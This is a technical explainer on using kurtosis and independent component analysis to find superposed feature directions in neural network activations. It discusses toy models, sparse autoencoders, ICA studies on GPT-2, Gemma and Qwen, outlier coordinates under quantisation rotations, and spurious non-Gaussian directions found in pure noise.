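A feature's amplitude is zero when its property is absent from the input, and most properties are absent from most inputs. Summing the feature directions, each scaled by its amplitude, gives the mixing model of ICA, with the amplitudes as sources and the directions as columns of the mixing matrix. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make this link in *From superposition to sparse codes* and also test directly whether activations add. They added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the total resembled its activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported this for activations but not for raw pixels.

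Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores n features in d dimensions, with n larger than d. The feature directions then can't all be orthogonal, but they can be nearly orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that compressed n numbers into fewer dimensions and then rebuilt them. Each number was zero with a set probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each network ended with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

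A network with five features and two dimensions, trained on inputs without zeros, represented two features at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues think it very unclear how far these results extend to real networks.

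### Interference

To measure how strongly feature 1 is present in an activation, project the activation onto f₁:

f₁·x = s₁ + s₂(f₁·f₂) + … + s_n(f₁·f_n)

The terms after s₁ are interference from other active features. If all the directions were orthogonal, every inner product between different directions would be zero and there would be no interference.

Elhage and colleagues measure how exposed feature 1 is to interference by summing (f₁·f_j)² over every other feature j. If the sum is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate feature 1's direction as strongly as feature 1 itself does. When n features have random directions in d dimensions, each squared inner product averages 1/d, so the sum is about n/d. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is about 10, and the representation works only because few features are active at once.

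### The kurtosis of the two kinds of direction

The projection of x onto any unit vector u is a weighted sum of the amplitudes, with weights w_i = u·f_i. If the amplitudes are independent, with equal variance and the same excess kurtosis K, the projection's excess kurtosis is K · Σw_i⁴/(Σw_i²)². Unless a source is named, the kurtosis values that follow are original calculations from this formula. These calculations assume unlimited data and feature directions spread out like random ones.

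For a random direction u, each weight is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/d. The squared weights average 1/d and the fourth powers average about 3/d², so

excess kurtosis ≈ K · (3n/d²)/(n/d)² = **3K/n**

The dimension cancels, so for a given K only the number of features matters.

Along f₁, feature 1 has weight 1 and the others still have weights of typical size 1/√d. The squared weights now add up to about 1 + n/d. The fourth powers add up to 1 + 3n/d², where the second term is negligible as long as n is much smaller than d². Therefore

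excess kurtosis ≈ **K/(1 + n/d)²**

Feature 1 contributes a share 1/(1 + n/d) of the variance, and the projection keeps the square of that share of K.

The simplest features are on-off, meaning s_i is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. K is then 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, as for any two-valued variable, which is roughly 1/p when p is small. The value for a random direction is then about 3/(pn), or 3 divided by the average number of features active at once.

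### A thousand dimensions and ten thousand features

Suppose d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, so that 100 features are active on average. K is then 95, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.03 for a random direction and 95/121, or about 0.8, for a feature direction. If p is 0.001 instead, ten features are active on average and K is 995. The excess kurtosis then rises to about 0.3 for a random direction and about 8 for a feature direction.

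At p = 0.01, the histogram along f₁ has two parts. In 99% of the activations, feature 1 is off and the projection contains only interference, which is close to Gaussian with standard deviation √(pn/d) ≈ 0.32. In the other 1%, the feature is on and shifts this Gaussian by one unit, or about three standard deviations. The shifted part is too small to form a separate peak, so it only thickens the right-hand tail. But among activations more than one unit above the centre of the main Gaussian, about 87% have the feature on. At p = 0.001, the interference has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the shifted part forms a separate peak.

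A feature's direction can be easy to find even when it is hard to tell whether the feature is active in a given case. Suppose we know all 10,000 directions and call a feature active if its projection, after subtracting the average interference, exceeds one half. With 100 features active, interference alone pushes about 5.7% of the inactive features over the threshold, giving more than 560 false positives alongside about 94 correct detections. With exactly ten features active, the same rule classifies all 10,000 features correctly in about 99.7% of cases.

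Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved that a similar threshold rule usually identifies exactly the active features if their expected number is well below d/log n. This requires evenly spread directions with small overlaps. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives a bound for random directions. Without noise, with amplitudes of 1 and a threshold of one half, k active features are safe if

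d ≥ 8k · log(2n/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of any error and the logarithm is natural. For δ = 1% in the example, this guarantees success with up to eight active features, so it is slightly more cautious than the Gaussian estimate. Vompa's simulations, with up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features, agreed closely with Gaussian estimates when errors were rare.

These results allow rare failures. If a linear readout must work for every possible combination of k active features, d must grow roughly as k², according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

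Kurtosis is an average over the whole data set, so it can pick out a direction at p = 0.01, where the threshold rule fails on individual inputs. Similarly, Wang and Seigal (2024) explain in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that when ICA has more sources than dimensions, one may still be able to recover the mixing matrix but not the sources.

### Where the contrast disappears

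Dividing the feature value by the random value cancels K, so sparser features raise both values but not their ratio. The ratio is n/(3(1 + n/d)²), which is about d²/(3n) when n is much larger than d. It falls to 1 at

**n = d²/3**

or about 333,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

This estimate leaves out the kurtosis of the interference, which is no longer negligible when n is this large. Including it changes the ratio to about 1 + d²/(3n) for n much larger than d. The contrast therefore fades gradually as n grows, and at n = d²/3 a feature direction still has twice the excess kurtosis of a random one. The table includes the interference and uses d = 1,000 and p = 0.001.

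| Number of features | Random direction | Feature direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 250 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 8.5 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| 333,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 1.3 |

Nobody knows how many features a real language model has. For a synthetic benchmark, the designers quoted in *how much superposition is there* chose 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, which they judged to be enough superposition to be realistic. With these numbers, the ratio would be about 12, and the feature count would be well below the limit of 197,000.

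### How this compares with known limits

Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, analysed nearly the same search. They drew n vectors a_i from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and looked for the unit vector u that maximises the sum of (a_i·u)⁴. This sum averages 3n for a random u and is about d² when u points along one of the vectors. The two values are equal when n = d²/3, as in the calculation above.

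Ge and Ma proved that for n vectors in d dimensions, with n between about d and d², the part of the sphere that scores at least slightly better than a random direction has exactly 2n local maxima. Each one lies close to one of the vectors or its opposite, so a search that starts slightly above the random level will climb to a feature. They conjecture that a search from a random start reaches that level in a few steps.

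Other methods use fourth-order statistics without climbing. They compute the fourth cumulants of all combinations of four columns, a table with d⁴ entries called the fourth cumulant tensor. Wang and Seigal write it as

κ₄ = λ₁ f₁⊗f₁⊗f₁⊗f₁ + … + λ_n f_n⊗f_n⊗f_n⊗f_n

where λ_i is the fourth cumulant of amplitude i, and each term holds all the products of four entries of f_i. Breaking the table into these terms recovers the directions.

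An algorithm called FOOBI does this for n up to some constant times d², as *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* explains. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, criticise its heavy use of computation and memory, and point out that its guarantee requires every source to have positive kurtosis. Their method replaces fourth cumulants with covariance matrices that weight the data points unequally. It needs the n matrices f_i f_iᵀ to be linearly independent, which limits n to d(d + 1)/2, or 500,500 when d = 1,000. In experiments it worked up to about d²/4 (250,000 for the same d), and they conjecture that this holds generally. They could prove only a much lower limit of about 2d · log d (about 13,800).

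The data can determine more directions than these algorithms can find. If none of the sources is Gaussian, the full distribution of x determines the directions for any n, provided that no two are parallel. Wang and Seigal showed that with one Gaussian source and typical directions, the mixing matrix is identifiable if n ≤ d(d − 1)/2 but not if n > d(d − 1)/2 + 1. With two Gaussian sources, it is not identifiable for any n, as in ordinary ICA.

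Fourth-order statistics alone lie between these cases. Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, reports that for random directions the decomposition of a fourth-order table is unique for n up to order d³, but known polynomial-time algorithms work only when n is well below d². He also proves that a broad class of algorithms fails above d² on a closely related problem, which is evidence, but not proof, that no fast method exists in that range. So d²/3 lies where efficient recovery seems to become hard, even though the fourth-order table still determines the directions.

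### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes many independent features of equal strength, with directions spread out as if chosen at random. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, starting from d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, and includes the kurtosis of the interference.

| Change | Random direction | Feature direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| One feature active on average | 3 | 85 |
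| Amplitude uniform between 0 and 1 when on | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| This feature half as strong as the others | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| This feature twice as strong as the others | 0.03 | 8 |
| 100 other features ten times as strong | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Inputs alternate between 50 and 150 active features | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Another feature has the opposite direction | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| All directions share a component of length 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

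When only one feature is active on average, even random projections are far from Gaussian. Activations with more active features are longer, so the data behave like a scale mixture of Gaussians. This variation in length accounts for almost all of the value for random directions, 3/(pn), which matches the 3/λ in Dümbgen and Zerial's Poisson example. The value for feature directions is still about 28 times as high.

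At the other extreme, if the features are on about 21% of the time, K is zero and so are both values.

If a feature's amplitude varies when it is on, K increases and both values rise together, as in the third row of the table. Differences in strength between features matter more. A feature at half strength contributes a quarter of the variance it would at full strength, and when its share of the variance is small, the kurtosis depends on the square of that share, so halving or doubling the strength changes the result about tenfold.

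A few very strong features also make weak features harder to distinguish from random projections. In the sixth row, 1% of the features produce half the variance, so a random projection behaves like a sum of about 400 features instead of 10,000. Its excess kurtosis rises to 0.7, close to the 0.9 for a weak feature, while the strong features reach about 66. Vompa found that the strengths of active features fall off steeply in language models, and less so in networks that process images.

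Features may fire together, so that some inputs activate more of them than others. If half the inputs have about 50 active features and half have about 150, the squared lengths of the activation vectors vary as in the earlier two-scale cloud, and excess kurtosis rises by roughly 0.75 in every direction. Dividing each activation vector by its length brings the excess kurtosis back to nearly zero in a random direction and leaves it at about 1 in a feature direction.

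Dividing by length can't help if particular features are on together. If features 1 and 2 are always on at the same time, the data contain a single feature in the direction f₁ + f₂, and no amount of data could separate the two. The excess kurtosis is about 2.7 along f₁ + f₂ but only about 0.8 along f₁ or f₂. Even partial overlap misleads the search, because once each feature is on in about one in six of the cases where the other is on, the direction halfway between them has higher excess kurtosis than either.

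Training can place related features close together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so that their interference helps with decoding. Suppose ten independent features have directions with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair. Each direction scores about 0.9, but the direction through the middle of the group scores about 1.2, so a search could report the group as one feature.

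Opposite pairs, like those in the toy networks, instead put both features on one line, so the histogram has a bump on each side of the centre and the excess kurtosis increases. The sign of the projection separates the two features, which kurtosis cannot do.

Real feature directions are unlikely to be random. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues this from the rich structure in maps of features extracted from language models.

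The last row of the table shows the most damaging case, in which every feature direction has a component of length 0.3 along one shared direction. That component accounts for only 9% of each feature's squared length, but the active features all add up along it, so the variance there becomes about 100 times that of other directions. The sum of squared overlaps rises from 10 to about 89, and the feature direction then scores slightly lower than a random one.

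### What whitening can still do

Whitening can't make n directions orthogonal in d dimensions when n is larger than d, as Podosinnikova and colleagues point out. But it can correct much of the unevenness. After whitening, suppose feature i contributes along a vector v_i, whose length includes the feature's strength. The covariance matrix is now the identity, so

v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_n v_nᵀ = I

Frame theory, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues apply to superposition, calls a set of vectors with this property a tight frame. The total variance along v_i is 1, and feature i contributes |v_i|² of it. Taking the trace of both sides, which adds up the diagonal entries, gives

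|v₁|² + … + |v_n|² = d

So on average, a feature contributes d/n of the variance along its own whitened direction, whatever the original directions and strengths were. If the shares are equal, each feature direction has an excess kurtosis of about K(d/n)². At p = 0.01 this is about 0.95, slightly higher than the 0.8 without whitening.

When all the features share a component, whitening shrinks that dimension and raises the feature value from 0.02 to about 1. When 100 features are ten times as strong as the others, whitening lowers the random value from 0.7 to about 0.05, while the weak features stay at about 0.8. Whitening doesn't make all features equal, because no share can exceed 1 and the strong features still have shares of about 0.9. It also doesn't remove dependence between features that fire together.

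The search can no longer keep each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones, because that would allow at most d results. Podosinnikova and colleagues suggest running their algorithm many more times than there are features, each time with a new random setting, and then grouping the results into n clusters. The same approach suits a search by kurtosis, although features with nearly parallel directions may end up in one cluster.

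## What has been measured in language models?

Interference from many other features should be roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so a feature's own direction should stand out for its heavy tails. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues made this argument in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and tested it on small Pythia language models. They found only a weak link between heavy tails and how easily a direction could be explained. A larger comparison in 2026 found a much clearer difference between random directions and those researchers treat as features.

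### Sparse autoencoders and the first correlations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds such activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. For an activation x, the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained computes

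c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc

where the rows of M are the dictionary directions, b is a vector of offsets and each entry of c is the activity of one direction. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

|x − x̂|² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises activity, which pushes most entries of c to zero.

Cunningham and colleagues scored each direction automatically. GPT-4 read five text fragments in which the direction was highly active and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the direction's activity on ten other fragments, five in which it was highly active and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

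The paper's text gives these scores a correlation of 0.19 with skewness and 0.24 with kurtosis, but the accompanying table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Kurtosis therefore accounts for 2% to 6% of the variation in scores, depending on which figure is used. Variance had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02).

This was a poor test of whether features are less Gaussian than random directions, because it compared dictionary directions only with one another, and training had already selected them all for sparse activity. The scoring may also favour heavy tails, since half of the test fragments have unusually high activity and are easy to pick out. Cunningham and colleagues recognised this concern and rescored the directions on random fragments alone. The scores fell a lot, though the dictionary directions still did better than the alternatives. Automated scores are also a weak measure because untrained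 networks often get scores similar to those of trained ones, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the SAE with coordinate axes, random directions, principal components and ICA. ICA scored best of the four alternatives, which they attributed to its search for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE scored clearly higher than ICA in early layers, but the two were comparable by layer 4. ICA was fitted to less data, about 4 million activations, because it converged slowly.

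### A comparison over a million tokens

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three sets of directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each model, they recorded the residual stream after every layer at one million token positions and divided each activation by its length. They measured the excess kurtosis of the projections onto 32,768 random directions per layer, onto the directions of publicly released SAEs, and onto the directions ICA found.

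Random projections were close to Gaussian in all three models. The SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and the ICA directions had the highest. One would expect this order if features have sparse, heavy-tailed activity. The project's web page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, states only that ICA directions "typically" have higher kurtosis than SAE directions.

Liu and Han list the excess kurtosis of 150 randomly chosen ICA components, 50 from each of three models. The values range from −1.1 to 298, and each model's median is between 17 and 24. For comparison, a Laplace distribution has an excess kurtosis of 3.

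ICA was bound to do well in this comparison because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. Its search used the log-cosh contrast and the comparison used kurtosis, but both respond to heavy tails. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't optimise kurtosis, but it isn't entirely independent evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a search for sparse dictionaries can be recast as a search for directions along which the data's projections have large fourth powers.

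The comparison between ICA and SAEs also puts the SAEs at a disadvantage, because it uses a different kind of vector for each method. Each ICA component has a reading vector and a writing vector. Projecting an activation onto the reading vector gives the component's score, and adding the writing vector to the activation raises that score. The two generally point in different directions when features overlap, because a good reading vector tilts away from sources of interference. Liu and Han projected onto ICA's reading vectors, but for the SAEs they used the decoder directions, which are writing vectors. In the earlier example where all features shared a component, whitening alone raised a feature's excess kurtosis from 0.02 to about 1, so some of ICA's lead may come from reading features with less interference.

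The random directions weren't whitened either, so they mostly reflect the parts of the activation space with the most variance, which could be more or less Gaussian than the rest. Random directions drawn after whitening would be a better baseline for ICA.

### Length normalisation and the limit on components

Liu and Han normalised the lengths of activations because FastICA often failed to converge on raw ones. With a million raw activations from GPT-2 Small, it converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Dividing each activation by its length raised this to 8, and also accepting fits in which 95% of the components had converged raised it to 10.

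Normalisation also removes any scale mixture caused by differences in vector length. The finding that random projections are nearly Gaussian therefore applies to normalised activations, and projections of raw activations could have much heavier tails.

The order of the steps also matters. Liu and Han divided each activation by its length before centring and whitening, so when one coordinate is enormous, the division shrinks the others almost to zero. Whitening first would reduce this effect, but the tokens with these extreme values would then distort the whitening.

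Standard ICA can return at most one component per dimension of the data. For Gemma 2 2B that is 2,304 per layer, while one of the public SAEs has about 16,000 directions. Liu and Han halved the number of components whenever the fit for a layer failed to converge, so some layers ended up with fewer. The fit published as *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* has all 2,304 components in each of 26 layers, after exactly 50 iterations per layer. The identical iteration counts suggest a fixed stopping point, so some of these components may not have converged. If the network stores far more than 2,304 features, even a perfect fit must leave most of them out or blend them together.

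### Can people explain the components?

Annotators looked at the text where each of the 150 listed components was most active and labelled 142 of them, marking 127 labels as high-confidence. Of the 150, 54 responded mainly to particular words, such as "after", and others responded to phrases, citations, legal documents or video-game discussions.

The annotators could also test a label with new sentences. The "after" component of GPT-2 Small scored about −23 on "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", and +1.5 on "through" when it replaced "after". The sign is arbitrary in ICA, so only the size matters. A second expert ran similar tests on all 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partially supported.

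Sorting the components by their listed kurtosis gives a clearer pattern than the 2023 correlations:

| Excess kurtosis | Components | High confidence | Medium | Low or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 to 10 | 26 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 or more | 114 | 104 | 6 | 4 |

Nearly Gaussian components seldom got a confident label. Once kurtosis exceeded 2, further increases made little difference, which may help explain why Cunningham and colleagues found weak correlations among directions that were already sparse. Even a Gemma component with a kurtosis of 75 went unexplained, because it responded to apostrophes in a pattern that nobody could identify.

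These results depend heavily on the annotators, whom Liu and Han describe only as experts. The software displayed kurtosis next to the examples, so the annotators weren't blind to it, and the second expert saw the first label before testing it. The sample also excluded components that hadn't converged. Most importantly, the audit had no comparison group. People are good at finding patterns in text, so it is hard to judge 142 out of 150 without having annotators label random directions and SAE directions under the same procedure.

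### High kurtosis favours single words

Liu and Han also measured how much context each component depends on. For each example, they chose a token where the component was strongly active and kept only the last one, two, three or more tokens of the text ending there, up to 11. The context length was the smallest number of tokens that kept the component among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. They averaged this length over about 20 examples per component.

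Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. For example, the "after" component has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only the token itself, while a Gemma component that refers back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and needs more than eight tokens.

This is another possible explanation for the link between kurtosis and interpretability. Ranking directions by kurtosis would tend to put components that respond to a single word first, and a reader can recognize that pattern immediately in a list of examples. A component that tracks an argument over several sentences is harder to label, even if it has a larger effect on the model's output.

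Liu and Han treat this only as a correlation. Layer depth could explain part of the correlation, since early layers have many of the highest kurtosis values and their components are mostly single-word.

### Are the directions useful?

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because human labels don't show whether a component is useful for prediction or control. The first test, sparse probing, starts with texts from two groups, such as world news and other news. It selects the few features whose average activity differs most between the groups, then trains a classifier on those features alone. Averaged over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than principal components.

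A full set of ICA components carries exactly the same information as a full set of principal components, because ICA only rotates the whitened data. ICA's better scores than principal components with a few features therefore mean that non-Gaussian directions concentrate information about these topics more than high-variance directions do.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation, sets some features to zero and checks whether this disrupts the classifier for one topic without affecting the others. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the test removed few or moderately many features, but the SAEs caught up and could overtake it when the test removed more. ICA has at most 768 components in GPT-2 Small, each split into a positive and a negative feature, so removing 500 features removes about a third of the total. Liu and Han also note David Chanin's warning that scores on this test are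 sensitive to its settings.

ICA and SAEs found partly the same directions. The Gemma components in the audit had a median cosine of 0.43 with their closest SAE directions, with a range of 0.09 to 0.73. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the closest of 16,000 random directions, so the typical component had a real counterpart in the SAE dictionary, but the worst-matched component was no closer than chance.

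### Kurtosis across tokens and across coordinates

Other researchers report kurtosis in the hundreds for language models, but they measure it across coordinates instead of across tokens. Suppose a table of activations has one row per token and one column per coordinate. Cunningham and colleagues and Liu and Han projected every row onto one direction and measured the kurtosis of the resulting values, one per token. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured the kurtosis of the d entries in a single row.

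Excess kurtosis across a token's coordinates can be large even when every projection is Gaussian across tokens. Suppose an activation has 1,000 coordinates, each with standard Gaussian noise, and the first always has 50 added to it. Across the coordinates of a typical token, the excess kurtosis is about 500, because one entry is enormous. But across tokens, every projection is exactly Gaussian, because adding a constant only shifts the histogram.

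A single token's coordinates can also look Gaussian when some projections across tokens do not. In the earlier example with 10,000 features in random directions, about ten of them active at once, the 1,000 coordinates of any one token look like draws from a Gaussian. But the projections of many tokens onto any one feature direction have an excess kurtosis of about 8.

Kurtosis across coordinates tests whether the coordinate axes are special, and rotating the data changes it, sometimes drastically. Kurtosis across tokens tests whether the data look non-Gaussian along a particular direction. Rotating the data moves that direction but leaves the kurtosis along it unchanged.

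### Why do the coordinate axes stand out?

In the residual stream of a language model, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, and they are often the same ones whatever the input. In theory, though, the stream's axes should be no more special than random directions. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so rotating it and adjusting the matrices to match should leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

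Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed the large coordinates to Adam, the optimiser commonly used to train language models. Adam scales each parameter's update based on the size of that parameter's past gradients. Its updates therefore depend on the choice of axes, unlike ordinary gradient steps. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, they also confidently ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the source. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, reproduced the large coordinates in a model with 12 million parameters and found that they disappeared under stochastic gradient descent, which takes ordinary gradient steps.

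Kaul and colleagues tested more combinations on GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before tracking their size. The kurtosis values below are calculated across coordinates without subtracting 3, so a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
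|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One scale for all coordinates | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One scale for all coordinates | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One scale for all coordinates | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One scale for all coordinates | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One scale for all coordinates | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | A separate scale for each coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

(The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others.)

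The top row supports Elhage and colleagues, because kurtosis is high under Adam even when normalisation treats all the coordinates alike. But the bottom row shows that changing the optimiser isn't enough to remove the outliers, because giving each coordinate its own scale also makes the axes special. All the models in the table used a modified attention mechanism that lets them attend to nothing. With standard attention, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3 to 323.

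Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are by-products of training and don't represent anything in the input. This fits with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the coordinate axes in Pythia were no more interpretable than random directions. High kurtosis across coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the axes are features.

### Rotating the outliers away

Outlier coordinates cause problems for quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 levels. If these are spaced evenly from −100 to 100 to include a coordinate of 100, they lie more than 13 apart, and coordinates close to 1 in size lose nearly all their detail.

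One remedy is to rotate the activations first and build the opposite rotation into the weights, so that the model's output stays the same. *GyRot* (2026) explains that engineers often use a Hadamard matrix because computers can apply it quickly. In d dimensions, every entry is 1/√d or −1/√d, so when d is 4,096, an outlier of 100 adds or subtracts only about 1.6 in each coordinate.

The effect on kurtosis can be dramatic. In measurements from *SpinQuant* (2024), it exceeded 200 in many layers and fell to about 3 in every layer after a random rotation. *Rotate, Clip, and Partition* (2025) describes a similar change in the activations of LLaMA-2 7B, from "infinite" kurtosis to excess kurtosis near zero. (A finite list of numbers can't have infinite kurtosis, so the first value probably reflects a numerical overflow.)

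Most of this drop follows from geometry. A random rotation gives any fixed activation a random direction, so its coordinates look Gaussian when d is large, whatever the activation encodes. A kurtosis of 3 after rotation therefore doesn't mean that the activations have lost their structure or that no non-Gaussian directions exist across tokens.

Hadamard matrices are less random, and rotating with them can push the excess kurtosis below the Gaussian value of 0. If a single outlier dominates a token, half the rotated coordinates lie near a positive value and half near its negative, so the excess kurtosis falls from close to its maximum to nearly −2. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) derives the clusters that several outliers produce, and reports that in two layers with massive outliers, rotation made the quantisation error larger than it was without rotation. *DFRot* (2024)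 found that rotation reduced the error for most tokens but helped little for those with massive activations.

The largest coordinate still shrinks in such cases. A Hadamard rotation can't produce a coordinate larger than the sum of the original absolute values divided by √d, so the maximum must fall whenever the average absolute value is less than 1/√d times the largest. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) reports that in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models the maximum fell for every sampled token, including those that didn't meet this condition. But a smaller maximum doesn't guarantee a smaller rounding error. Before rotation, rounding an ordinary coordinate to zero causes an error equal to its small value. After rotation, every coordinate contains a share of the outlier, and rounding can change each one by more than an ordinary coordinate's original value.

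## How much data does the search need before its finds can be trusted?

A search can find directions that look non-Gaussian even in pure noise. In Johnstone's example, projecting a standard Gaussian cloud onto the direction of one of its points makes that point look like an outlier. In d dimensions, the chosen point projects to its own length, about √d, while the projections of the other points follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

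### Aiming at a single point

The outlier adds d²/N to the average fourth power of the projections and d/N to their variance, so

excess kurtosis ≈ (3 + d²/N)/(1 + d/N)² − 3

which is close to **d²/N** when N is much larger than d. With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions it is 7.7, the same as for the earlier sample of 1,000 Gaussian values with one changed to 10.

Aiming between k points is less effective, because each then projects to about √(d/k) and together they add only d²/(kN) to the kurtosis. A search for high kurtosis in noise therefore does best by aiming at a single point. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) reports a measured kurtosis of 88 in the direction of the point farthest from the center of a 256-dimensional noise cloud, where the true value was 0.

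Low kurtosis is harder to produce by accident, because a flat or two-humped histogram needs most of the points to move. Grozavescu and Girolami searched pure noise with 4 to 252 dimensions for the lowest excess kurtosis and found values of about

−6.36 · √(d/N)

as long as the result stayed above −1. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is −0.64. They also proved that once d is at least N − 1, with N even, some direction reaches −2 exactly, so the noise forms two equal spikes.

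### Why the histogram needs less data than the kurtosis

Both formulas reflect a limit on how far a choice of direction can push the data. To push the projection of each point x_i by an amount s_i, build u by adding up the vectors (s_i/d)·x_i. The points are nearly orthogonal and have squared length d, so the squared length of u is about (s₁² + … + s_N²)/d. It has to equal 1, which gives

s₁² + … + s_N² ≈ d

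The analyst can thus shift the N points by any amounts whose squares add up to at most d. If only one point is shifted, it can move by √d, which is very large and becomes d² when raised to the fourth power. If all the points are shifted equally, each can move by only √(d/N).

One point in a million makes no visible difference to a histogram, so the search can change the histogram's overall shape only by spreading its effect evenly across the points. That stops working once N is well above d, but a single point can still distort the kurtosis unless N is well above d². With d = 10,000 and N = 1,000,000, for example, the histogram of noise is close to a bell curve in every direction, but a direction aimed at one point still has an excess kurtosis of nearly 100.

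### What noise can imitate

*Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) shows which histograms projections of pure Gaussian noise can produce as the number of data points, N, and the number of dimensions, d, grow together. The answer depends on the ratio d/N.

| Dimensions per data point | Histograms that some direction can produce |
|---|---|
| d/N grows without limit | Any distribution |
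| d/N is fixed above 1 | Any distribution with mean square below d/N − 1, and none with mean square above (√(d/N) + 1)² |
| d/N is fixed below 1 | Some mixtures of a Gaussian with another distribution, and nothing too far from the Gaussian |
| d/N shrinks to zero | Only the Gaussian |

Diaconis and Freedman had already proved the last case in 1984.

When d is larger than N, an analyst can choose the histogram of the projected data. Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023) set out the steps in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*. The analyst picks the N projected values, a₁ to a_N, and solves the N equations u·x_i = a_i for the direction u. Solutions exist because there are more unknowns than equations. The shortest has a squared length of about the mean square of the a's divided by (d/N − 1). If this is below 1, the analyst can bring u to length 1 by adding a component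 at right angles to all the data, which leaves the projections unchanged. With 1,000 points in 3,000 dimensions, the analyst can pick any 500 points and find a direction that sends them to +1 and the rest to −1.

Whitening makes this case worse. If d is at least N − 1 and the points are in general position, whitening moves them to the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Every data set of N points then looks the same up to rotation, so searching the whitened data cannot reveal any structure in the original.

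When there are more points (N) than dimensions (d), the analyst can no longer control where all the points land in a projection but can still control some. For example, with twice as many points as dimensions, the analyst can make a quarter of them follow any distribution with mean square below 1, while the rest stay Gaussian. Bickel and colleagues also showed that no projection can differ from the Gaussian by more than an unspecified constant times √((d/N) · log(N/d)). They measured the difference as the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the share of projected values below the threshold and the share expected under the Gaussian.

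Restricting the search to sparse directions, which combine only a few columns, removes most of these false finds. If the number of columns used is a vanishing fraction of N, every projection of the noise looks Gaussian even when d/N stays fixed. The restriction also limits how much a single point can raise the kurtosis. Suppose we have a million points in 2,304 dimensions and project them onto the direction of one point, using only its ten largest coordinates. The squares of those coordinates add up to about 100, so the point adds about 100²/1,000,000 = 0.01 to the excess kurtosis, instead of the 5.3 it would add if we used all its coordinates.

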